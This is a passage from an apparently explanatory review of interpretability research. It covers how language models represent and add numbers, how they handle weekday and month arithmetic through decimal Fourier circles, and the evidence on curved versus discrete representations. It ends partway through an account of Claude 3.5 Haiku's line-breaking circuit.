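Feucht and colleagues therefore copied the state into a task where 14 and 2 are different answers. They joined the answer subspaces for months and for addition, then copied the contents at layer 18 from a month question into an addition prompt. With "six months after August" as the source, the model answered 14. Across all sources, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers in the addition prompt, although both correspond to September, and the patch never made a month a more likely answer.

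If layer 18 had already reduced the sum to an angle on the circle of months, the two ways of reaching September would have given the same number. A table that stores a month for each pair of inputs doesn't predict these numbers either.

Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the cyclic tasks can use an ordinary sum. If they can, patching the contents from "6 + 8 =" into a month question should produce "February", whatever the question originally asked. At layer 18, these patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three tasks. For months, the success rate was close to the unpatched model's accuracy for sums of the same size, so many of the failures may come from the step that turns a sum into a month.

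Questions that the model got wrong are also evidence of the same step. The sum for "twenty months after October" is 30. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from wrongly answered month questions like this one into addition prompts, the model output the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

### Decimal circles

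The sum in the located subspace also lies on circles, but not on a circle of twelve. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to read

sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T)

from the activation, where n is the sum and T is a period between 1 and 150. Such a pair of directions is a Fourier feature, which holds a number as an angle. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. They also worked for 50 and 100, although at that length neighbouring periods were about as readable, and the researchers chose these two partly because they suit decimal numbers. When they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, they found the sums on the same decimal circles, even though these tasks have natural periods of 12, 7 and 24.

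Several circles together identify one number. For example, the answer to "What time will it be four hours after 18:00?" is 22, and its angle on each circle is the angle for 18 plus the angle for 4, less any full turns.

| Period | Angle for 18 | Angle for 4 | Angle for 22 | Numbers below 100 at this angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, … 98 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, … 97 |
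| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, … 92 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22, 72 |

Only 22 appears in every row. A single circle with period 100 could also distinguish all these numbers, but 21 and 22 would be just 3.6° apart on it. On a circle with period 2, they are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons for period 2, the model shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. The periods also fit the answers that were too large by 100. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle.

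To see how the model computes these angles, the researchers looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output lies largely in the subspace for sums. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. These 28 fall into separate groups, one for each period, and include all the neurons that matter for months and weekdays.

Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B computes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two results. In one of the neurons for period 5, the first factor is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is large when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The product scales a fixed output direction in the plane for period 5. Six neurons share this plane, and their scaled directions add up to a vector that points roughly to the correct sum modulo 5.

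In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons meet Feucht and colleagues' criterion for reading one input with one factor and the other input with the other factor. The researchers suggest that this lets the model combine the inputs by multiplication. The Clock algorithm also requires multiplying features of the two inputs, so Llama-3.1-8B may well do something like rotation, but on the decimal circles.

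Switching neurons off shows how much the model's accuracy depends on these 28. The table gives accuracy for offsets within one cycle. Its figures come from an appendix, where the results for the unmodified model differ slightly from those in the main text.

| Task | Unmodified | 28 neurons off | All others in that MLP off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
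| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's useful contribution. Other parts of the model also contribute, because accuracy without these neurons stays well above guessing on every task. The set probably omits some neurons with long periods, since the additions that fail when only the 28 are active mostly involve large numbers.

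The circle of months at the word "August" was consistent with rotation, addition or a stored table. The decimal circles were more useful as evidence because DAS had first located the subspace that holds the combined result. Circles with periods of 5 and 10 place 14 and 2 at different points, as the patching results require, while a circle with a period of 12 would place them at the same point. The researchers used the subspace to find the 28 neurons, and the circles then helped explain what each group of neurons computes.

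### What remains uncertain

Feucht and colleagues also used the probes for steering. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and setting its angles to those for 6 should produce "June". Averaged over prompts, this worked for all four tasks, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their normal radius. Activations that large are far from anything the model normally produces, so the result is weaker evidence about normal computation than the patches are. Steering also varied between prompts, working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January".

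The weekday results are the least consistent. With Monday counted as 1, patches from weekday questions into addition problems gave answers that were consistently 4 too large, as if Monday were 5. Steering, however, worked best with Saturday counted as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The fall from 92% to 41% is good evidence that the model relies on its addition neurons for weekday questions, but exactly which sum it computes for "four days after Monday" is unknown.

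How the model turns 14 into February is also unexplained. The circle of answers appears in layers 22 to 25, after the addition, and may have a role in this step. The tests covered only one model and only questions that count forwards, not ones like "four months before July". Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues found the circle of answers, could use a different method.

### How do language models add ordinary numbers?

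If Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by addition, the next question is how it adds. Researchers found the relevant geometry before they agreed on an algorithm. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, who found Fourier features in several language models. In their account, MLP layers use features with long periods to approximate the size of an answer, while attention layers use features with short periods to determine remainders.

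In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the activation for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine functions: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of *a* with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sines and cosines trace circles, and the linear term *a* stretches them into what they call a generalised helix.

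"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the fit in GPT-J by replacing the activation for the first number in a prompt where that number was wrong. Inserting the real activation for the right number raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. The fitted point on the helix raised it by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, where the principal components were better.

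A straight line alone would be too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers that explained 99.7% of the variation in their first 50 principal components. Adding positions along this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, whereas GPT-J got more than 80% right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for a + b at the last position and concluded that GPT-J uses the Clock. In their account, attention brings the helices for a and b to this position, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into an answer. The evidence for these stages is stronger than the evidence that the algorithm is the Clock. In small networks, Clock and Pizza differ in how they get from the inputs to the sum, and either could produce a helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge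 that they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and suspected that that model's multiplying neurons allow a modified algorithm. Feucht and colleagues later examined those neurons.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied all four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to explain most of the model's performance. They classified 91% of these neurons as implementing simple rules, or heuristics. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 by raising the scores of the numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it raises the scores of 158 and its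 neighbours, and neurons with other rules help single out 158.

Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on questions where the rule applies. Accuracy on other questions fell less. This is causal evidence that the rules matter. However, Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule by looking at the neurons, and they counted a match when the overlap passed 60%. They consider Fourier features a real but partial description.

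Nikankin and colleagues can count a neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 as a heuristic, and Feucht and colleagues can count the same neuron as part of a circle with period 10. The two accounts differ on whether the model has an intermediate sum. An unordered collection of rules can produce an answer without one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the patches from months to addition are evidence for an intermediate sum, because rules for choosing months give no reason to expect 14. Heuristics may still describe the later layers well, where the model has to turn the sum into an answer. Mistakes don't show which account is right, since the month questions show that a model can add correctly and fail afterwards.

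Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that language models represent each decimal digit of a number on its own circle. They found that when Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its errors are multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had gotten one digit wrong. Their probes recovered all the digits of a number with an average accuracy of 91% in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also reports that in deeper layers, digits form clusters arranged in a circle.

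Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the digit circles by moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle in prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Flipping the tens digit should change the answer from 375 to 325. The model gave the exact intended number only 10 to 15% of the time, although about half of its answers were close. A comparable intervention on a straight-line representation succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the model probably also represents the number in other ways.

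The digit circles and the helix are hard to tell apart by shape. The circle for the units digit is the same as the helix's circle with period 10. A circle for the tens digit puts 10 to 19 all at one point, while on a circle with period 100 each number sits slightly further around than the last. But the smooth circle accounts for about 97% of the variance of an ideal stepped one, so a good fit to either is weak evidence against the other.

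They suggest different algorithms. Adding 18 and 4 digit by digit requires a carry, because 8 + 4 is 12, but adding their angles on a circle with period 100 does not. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for carrying errors in GPT-J, whose wrong numbers were off by exactly 10 in more than 70% of cases. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits required a carry. The errors fit the circles better, since numbers 10 apart have the same angles for periods of 2, 5 and 10. However, these results are for numbers that GPT-J reads as single tokens. For ten-digit additions, *Close enough?* cites work by Wen and colleagues, who traced off-by-one errors to a noisy carry signal.

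The accounts broadly agree that language models represent numbers partly through features that repeat with decimal periods, and that changing these features affects the answer. They disagree on whether the model computes the answer by multiplying sines and cosines, processing digits with carries, or combining many separate rules that each favor certain answers.

More precise measurements of shape may not resolve this, because related quantities share shapes. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examined addition and multiplication in the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. For each quantity, such as a digit or a carry, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues checked whether they could decode it at the last position, which shape it formed, whether the shape remained after they removed related quantities, and whether changing it affected the output.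 Wherever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, that shape was either a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the number.

Of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing, 81% had a shape that Kumar and colleagues classify as inherited from a related quantity, and only 46 passed all four tests. The thresholds are strict, and the classification depends on which related quantities the researchers list. In 23 × 17, for example, the product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines the last digit of the answer, so any shape for that digit is likely to count as inherited. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as others, so the model may still use them. But inheritance means that a circle with period 10 at the last position could belong to the sum, to the last digit of an input or to a carry, and each of these would suggest a different algorithm.

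## Is a fitted curve something the model represents, or only a line through points?

Researchers can measure a shape only at the values they test. The circle of weekdays, for example, consists of seven clusters of activations and a curve fitted through them. Claims about the model's algorithm depend on whether the model uses the points between the clusters. If the model rotates a continuous angle, rotating a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday by two days should move it halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. If the model first maps the activation to one of seven days, moving the activation away from Monday should have almost no effect until it crosses the border with another day, where the answer should change abruptly.

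### How researchers fit a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted curves to activations in Llama 3.1 8B. For weekdays, they asked 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token after layer 28 of 32. They then took four steps:

1. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA.
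2. Average the activations of all questions that have the same correct answer. This gives seven averages, called centroids.
3. Give each centroid a coordinate along the future curve. For weekdays and months this is its angle in the plane of the first two principal components, and for letters and ages it is the place in the sequence.
4. Draw a cubic spline, a smooth curve with a separate cubic polynomial for each stretch, exactly through the centroids. For weekdays and months, the ends join.

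The spline passes through every centroid however the centroids are arranged, so a perfect fit at these points is no evidence that the model represents the curve. Suppose seven centroids are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A closed spline and a set of straight segments can both pass through all seven, but halfway between two neighbours the spline is 0.998 from the centre and the segment is 0.901 from it.

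One check is to fit the curve with some values left out. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) moved activations towards random points on a spline of weekdays while a model answered unrelated prompts. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 for whether they mentioned weekdays, stayed fluent, followed the instruction and covered different days. Leaving some days out of the fit lowered the score only from 1.71 to 1.69 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1.93 to 1.84 in Google's Gemma-3-27B. A curve fitted without those days therefore still leads to text about weekdays. However, the score doesn't measure whether a missing day appears at its proper place on the curve. In Llama, points from a flat subspace around the average weekday activation scored 1.81, so the task doesn't require a curve.

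### Which shape do the points have?

The choice of curve also needs evidence. Kumar and colleagues compared candidate shapes for quantities in arithmetic, such as a digit or a sum. Each shape is a list of functions of the value v. In these functions, s is v rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ω is 2π divided by the period.

| Shape | Functions |
|---|---|
| Line | s |
| Circle | cos ωv, sin ωv |
| Open helix | cos ωv, sin ωv, s |
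| Torus | cos ω₁v, sin ω₁v, cos ω₂v, sin ω₂v |
| Ribbon | cos ωv, sin ωv, s, s·cos ωv, s·sin ωv |

The ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value. Each hypothesis models an activation's coordinates as weighted sums of the functions that define the shape, plus noise. The evidence for a shape is the probability of the observed activations, averaged over all possible weights. A shape with more functions can fit more arrangements, but it also spreads its probability over more of them, so its evidence is higher only if the extra functions improve the fit enough to outweigh this. Kumar and colleagues accepted a shape if its evidence was at least about 150 times that of a baseline, a cubic polynomial with no repeating part.

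In 1,457 comparisons, the ribbon had the highest evidence 1,208 times, the torus 230 times, the baseline 13 times, the circle 4 times and the open helix twice. This refines the earlier finding of a number helix, because a ribbon becomes an open helix when the weights of its last two functions are zero. The preference for the ribbon may reflect only a slight but consistent departure from a helix, since evidence accumulates over problems and most comparisons used thousands of them. Naming a shape also tells us little when a quantity has few values. For example, circles with periods of 10, 5, 10/3 and 5/2, together with a term that alternates between even and odd digits, can reproduce any arrangement of the ten digits.

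In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) included an option missing from these candidates, a set of unordered clusters. For each hypothesis, they defined the ideal distance between any two values: the distance along a line, the distance across a circle, or, for clusters, 1 between any two different values. They looked for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces these distances and measured its error on held-out activations. Calendar dates formed a circle, and other expressions of time formed lines or clusters. Tiblias and colleagues warn that the errors for different shapes are often close, so they accepted a single best shape only after repeated statistical tests.

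Dates leave smaller gaps than months do because there are 365 of them. But neither method can test the gaps between weekdays, because the distances between the seven days would be the same whether the model represents them as seven separate states arranged in a circle or as points on a continuous ring. To tell which it is, researchers need activations that lie in the gaps, which they can create by steering or look for by running unusual inputs.

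### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues created such activations. They first fitted a second curve, to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each weekday and one for all other tokens together. The distance between two outputs p and q is the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. The averaged outputs for the seven answers also form a ring in calendar order, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days.

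They then compared distances in activation space with distances along the output curve. The table shows the correlations.

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight through activation space |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The weekday result is weak evidence about the gaps. Of the 91 points in that comparison, 84 are interpolated on both curves, so it mostly compares two splines that pass through the same seven days in the same order. On a perfect circle, even straight-line distances correlate at about 0.98 with distances along the circle. The result for ages is more informative, since it uses 91 real centroids and no interpolated points.

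The steering experiment replaced the activation at the last token with each of 50 points along a path between two centroids, for example from Monday to Thursday. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, tokens unrelated to weekdays sometimes became more likely than any single day.

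Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by adding up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across the four tasks, steering along the curve did 2.8 times better on average. Part of the difference may come from how much of the activation each method replaced. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 fitted dimensions of the prompt's activation, whereas straight-line steering replaced all of it.

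In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search began on the straight line between two centroids, and its objective didn't include the activation curve, but the paths it found still bent towards that curve. They matched it with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was also better than a straight line's for months (0.75 against 0.32), letters (0.78 against 0.23) and ages (0.47 against 0.24). This is the better evidence that the model's output depends on the curved arrangement, though it concerns only the last few layers.

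Some quantities have natural values between any two points. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car drives out of a valley. The curve runs through the average activations for 100 narrow ranges of position, so little of it is interpolated. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, while steering straight across produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances on the activation and output curves, but this adds little because they calculated the "output" from the activation's distance to points on the activation curve. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes a similar case in models that process images and text. When a picture changed from yellow through orange to red in 11 steps, its representation moved gradually from one concept to the other.

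### Seven states at an early layer

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested in *Spokes, Not a Ring* whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the stretch of the curve between Monday and Tuesday, even though no weekday lies there. They fitted the same kind of closed spline, but at the weekday's own token and after layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then moved the activation around the ring in equal steps and observed the late activations and output probabilities at the end of the sentence.

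Moving along the ring changed the output in steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change between weekdays. This contrast grew stronger from layer to layer, so it doesn't arise only in the final conversion to words. Steering near the output, at layer 28, produced a much smoother response.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28, combining all directions of change. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day of the week, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier studies had found that models respond weakly to small changes around activations they normally produce, so the researchers take the minima as a sign of seven separate states.

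The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. In Llama, sensitivity to changes along the ring was 3.71 times as high between the days as at the days. The ratio was 6.68 in Mistral 7B and 1.34 in GPT-2 XL. For all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so GPT-2 XL had practically no spokes by this measure.

### Looking for inputs that fill the gaps

Time of day might fill the space between weekdays, since late on Monday is close to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found that words such as "early" and "late" move a weekday's activation towards the previous or next day. Gupta and colleagues later found the same with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays are 44° to 60° apart. If a full day filled an average gap of 51°, 6.3° would be only about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts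 of similar size.

They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the hour the model predicted. Moving the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far off the ring, along the average difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by 1.1 hours in one direction and 1.8 hours in the other. The model therefore uses time of day but represents it almost entirely outside the ring.

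Gupta and colleagues tested whether uncertainty between two days could also fill the gaps, and their results suggest that it mostly does not. They varied sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" from certainty about one day to certainty about the other. They read the activation at the final full stop. As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. At an even split, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre, and its angle to the nearest spoke had hardly changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke.

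The average of these activations can fall between two days even if no single activation lies there, so a curve fitted to averages could have suggested a smooth path. The pattern was clear for days two or three apart, but the spokes for neighbouring days are too close together for the two clusters to separate cleanly.

A broader search used 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. At first the activations seemed to fill much of the plane. Activations for the same day were typically spread over 0.65 times the ring's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. The preceding text had shifted all seven days together without rotating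 the ring, so most of the points that seemed to lie between Monday and Tuesday were ordinary Monday or Tuesday activations moved by that shift.

### How firm is the evidence for discrete states?

The steps might come from the model's vocabulary, which has a word for each weekday and none for anything between them. Steering around the ring strongly changes the logits of these words, even where the model is very unlikely to produce them. When Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday words from the output, the effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The same pattern appeared in random sets of other words. The weekday logits therefore amplify the pattern but do not fully explain it.

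Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign that a model normally produces an activation, and that a different curve between the centroids might give different results. They also chose a concept with only seven values, which makes discrete states especially likely, and left colour and other continuous concepts to later work. The tests with clock times and web text depend less on the interpretation of sensitivity, and their results agree with it.

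### Why steering can be smooth and stepped in the same model

The two experiments move different variables. In Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, the ring at the word "Monday" holds the starting day, and the ring at the last token holds the answer. Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on these questions and found steps at the weekday token in layer 2 and a smooth response at the last token in layer 28. Steering at the weekday token gave the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 onward. Steering at the last token began to work only around layer 18, where the model combines the day with the offset.

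A simple readout can produce the smooth response. Suppose the remaining layers score each weekday by projecting the activation onto that day's direction. For an activation at distance r from the centre and angle θ, a day at angle θₖ scores r·cos(θ − θₖ). As θ moves from Monday to Tuesday, Monday's score falls and Tuesday's rises, and they are equal halfway. If the ring has radius 1, r falls to 0.22 at the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday. All seven scores there lie between −0.22 and 0.20, compared with 1 for a day at its own point, so an unrelated word can easily score higher. Smooth steering near the output therefore doesn't require any earlier layer to compute with positions between days.

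The results of Wurgaft and colleagues support a claim about the last stage of the algorithm, that the model holds the answer in a curved arrangement and the output depends on it. They note that they steered outputs directly and did not manipulate intermediate variables. The results of Gupta and colleagues count against the claim that the starting day is a continuous angle with meaningful values between the days, because a causal model with seven possible starting days fits their data better.

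This doesn't rule out rotation, because rotation by whole days needs only seven angles, and a later layer could round the result to the nearest day. It also doesn't distinguish a stored table from addition, because both can start from seven separate days. A researcher testing rotation this way would have to move the starting day slightly and check whether the combined result at layer 18 moves by the same angle.

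### Sparse autoencoders divide continuous shapes too

The directions that sparse autoencoders learn, called features, often respond to a single weekday. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that such features can appear even when the underlying shape is continuous, so they do not independently show that the states are discrete.

A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve in two ways. A small, fixed group of features can span the subspace that contains the whole curve, with the features' strengths changing gradually along it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Alternatively, different features can respond to different stretches of the curve, which they call tiling. They tested how autoencoders represent shapes using artificial data, made by adding up points from known circles, spheres, helices and other shapes in 128 dimensions.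 Capture worked best when the autoencoder used about four features per input. With more, it spread each shape over many overlapping features, which they call dilution.

In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, five kinds of sparse autoencoder all showed dilution on average, meaning that they used many more features to reconstruct a shape than the shape has dimensions. For years, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. An autoencoder's design favours features that detect single values, so a feature for "Monday" is weak evidence that the model represents Monday as a separate state. Steering with a single feature often works badly because one straight direction soon leaves a curved arrangement.

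Researchers can still recover a shape by finding the features that belong to it. Features on opposite sides of a ring may point in very different directions, so comparing their angles, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss the connection. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, a formula from physics for many interacting on–off units. If sᵢ is 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't, the probability of a pattern is proportional to

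exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

Here hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive for two features that tend to be active together and negative for two that exclude each other, as detectors for neighbouring stretches of a curve may do. Grouping features with strong positive or negative links recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed an unexpected shape that orders scientific text by its degree of measurement error and imprecision.

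A researcher can use such a group as one candidate variable in a causal model, instead of many separate features. The method can't show that the variable is continuous, because it records only which features are active together. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope", and treat smoothness as a working assumption.

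## When has geometry helped to establish an algorithm?

A curve fitted to activations is much better evidence about an algorithm when researchers can also find the weights that act on it. The strongest example in a commercial language model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published online in October 2025. The paper traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku ends a line of text in the right place, from the lengths of single tokens to the decision to end the line.

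### The task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model of such text has to predict when a newline token comes next, although its input contains no character counts and no visible margin.

In the study's main example, the line width is 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten more with its space and full stop, which would bring the line to 52, so the model should output a newline. If the text had described tin, the five characters of " tin." would have fitted.

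Any solution depends on the number of characters so far (i), the line width (k) and the length of the next word (ℓ). One algorithm computes the remaining room, r = k − i, and checks whether ℓ is at most r. Another compares i + ℓ with k, without computing r. Both break the line before "aluminum", the first because 10 is more than 8 and the second because 52 is more than 50.

Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed its newlines and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. Varying the width also helps the analysis distinguish i from r. At a single width, they always add up to the same number, so a probe for one could be reading the other.

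### From token lengths to a curve of counts

The average activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six principal components explain 95% of their variance. The counts don't lie along a straight line, even though a linear probe predicts them after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985.

The model builds this curve by adding up the outputs of many attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Gurnee and colleagues describe one head in the first layer. For about four tokens after a newline, it attends only to that newline, and its output raises the evidence for character counts of 5 to 20 and lowers it for 30 to 80. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. When it no longer attends to the newline at all, about eight tokens must have passed, so its default estimate is 40 characters, at roughly five per token.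 It then shifts the estimate down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long.

Other heads do the same over different stretches of the line of text. The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, so no single head could produce the curve, but the sum of their outputs is curved. The outputs of the five most important first-layer heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and those of eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The model therefore estimates the count from typical token lengths and corrects the estimate, rather than adding one character at a time. Probes trained to identify the exact count after layer 1 are still typically off by about five characters.

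### Why the curve ripples

The curve winds in and out, a pattern Gurnee and colleagues call rippling. They explain it as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping neighbouring counts distinguishable.

Placing the counts along a straight line through the origin would use only one dimension. But transformers rescale their activations, and points in the same direction become identical once they have the same length. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would keep them well apart but take up 150 dimensions.

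To see what lies in between, imagine the 150 counts arranged in a ring, so that there are no ends to worry about. Each count should have a vector similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to all others. If similarity depends only on the distance d between two counts, it is a sum of waves,

f(d) = c₀ + c₁ cos θ + c₂ cos 2θ + c₃ cos 3θ + …, with θ = 2πd/150.

Each wave after the constant requires a Fourier feature, which takes two dimensions. A narrow peak around d = 0 needs many waves. With only five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the constant and the two strongest waves. For a very narrow peak these have nearly equal weight, which gives

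f(d) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

| Distance between two counts | 0 | 30 | 44 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

Similarity falls below zero and then rises again because too few waves are left to cancel each other at long distances. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, known as ringing, in the cosines between Haiku's count vectors. The faster waves, which are the ripples, offset this drawback by moving neighbouring counts farther apart. With vectors of length 1, the distance between neighbouring counts is 0.042 on a plain circle, 0.059 with a second wave and 0.084 with a third.

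A simulation supports the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest. The points again formed a rippled curve.

However, ripples do not show that a model is counting. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found them in simple word embeddings, which have no attention heads and do no counting.

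### Turning one curve against another

At each newline, Haiku uses a second curve to represent the length of the line that just ended. To detect when the current line is nearing the width limit, it has to compare this length with the current line's character count, and certain attention heads make that comparison. A head multiplies the activation at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the activation at each earlier position by another matrix to get a key. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more the head attends to that key's position.

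Suppose that count i lies at the angle ωi on a circle and width k at the angle ωk. If the head's matrices turn the counts forward by ωε, the dot product is

cos ω(k − i − ε),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain. With ε = 8, it peaks at 42 characters out of 50 and also at 92 out of 100, so one rotation works for every width. Numbers on a straight line don't allow this. A linear map can only stretch or shift them, and the product of i and k keeps growing instead of peaking at a particular difference.

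Few rippled curves would allow this either, because the head applies the same matrices to every count and so must slide the whole curve along itself with a single linear map. Such a map exists for a curve made of sine and cosine waves. It turns the second wave twice as far as the first, the third three times as far, and so on. The curves in the simulation generally don't have such a map. In Haiku, waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, so its curve has nearly the right form.

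Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea of a twist on one head's weights. They trained probes for every count and every width, and compared the probes' directions before and after multiplying them by the head's query and key matrices. Before the multiplication, each count's probe aligned best with the probe for the equal width, but the cosine was only about 0.25. Afterwards, it aligned best with the probe for a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

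One such head is not enough, because a cosine is symmetric about its peak. A head that peaks at 11 remaining characters gives the same score for 5 and for 17, and Gurnee and colleagues found a head in Haiku that could barely distinguish the two. They correctly predicted from this head's nearly straight output that there had to be others. The first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, a second head's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Their sum traces an evenly spaced curve, and two dimensions explain 92% of the variance in the representation of remaining characters. Haiku therefore represents r, which an algorithm that compared i + ℓ with k would not need.

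### Does the next word fit?

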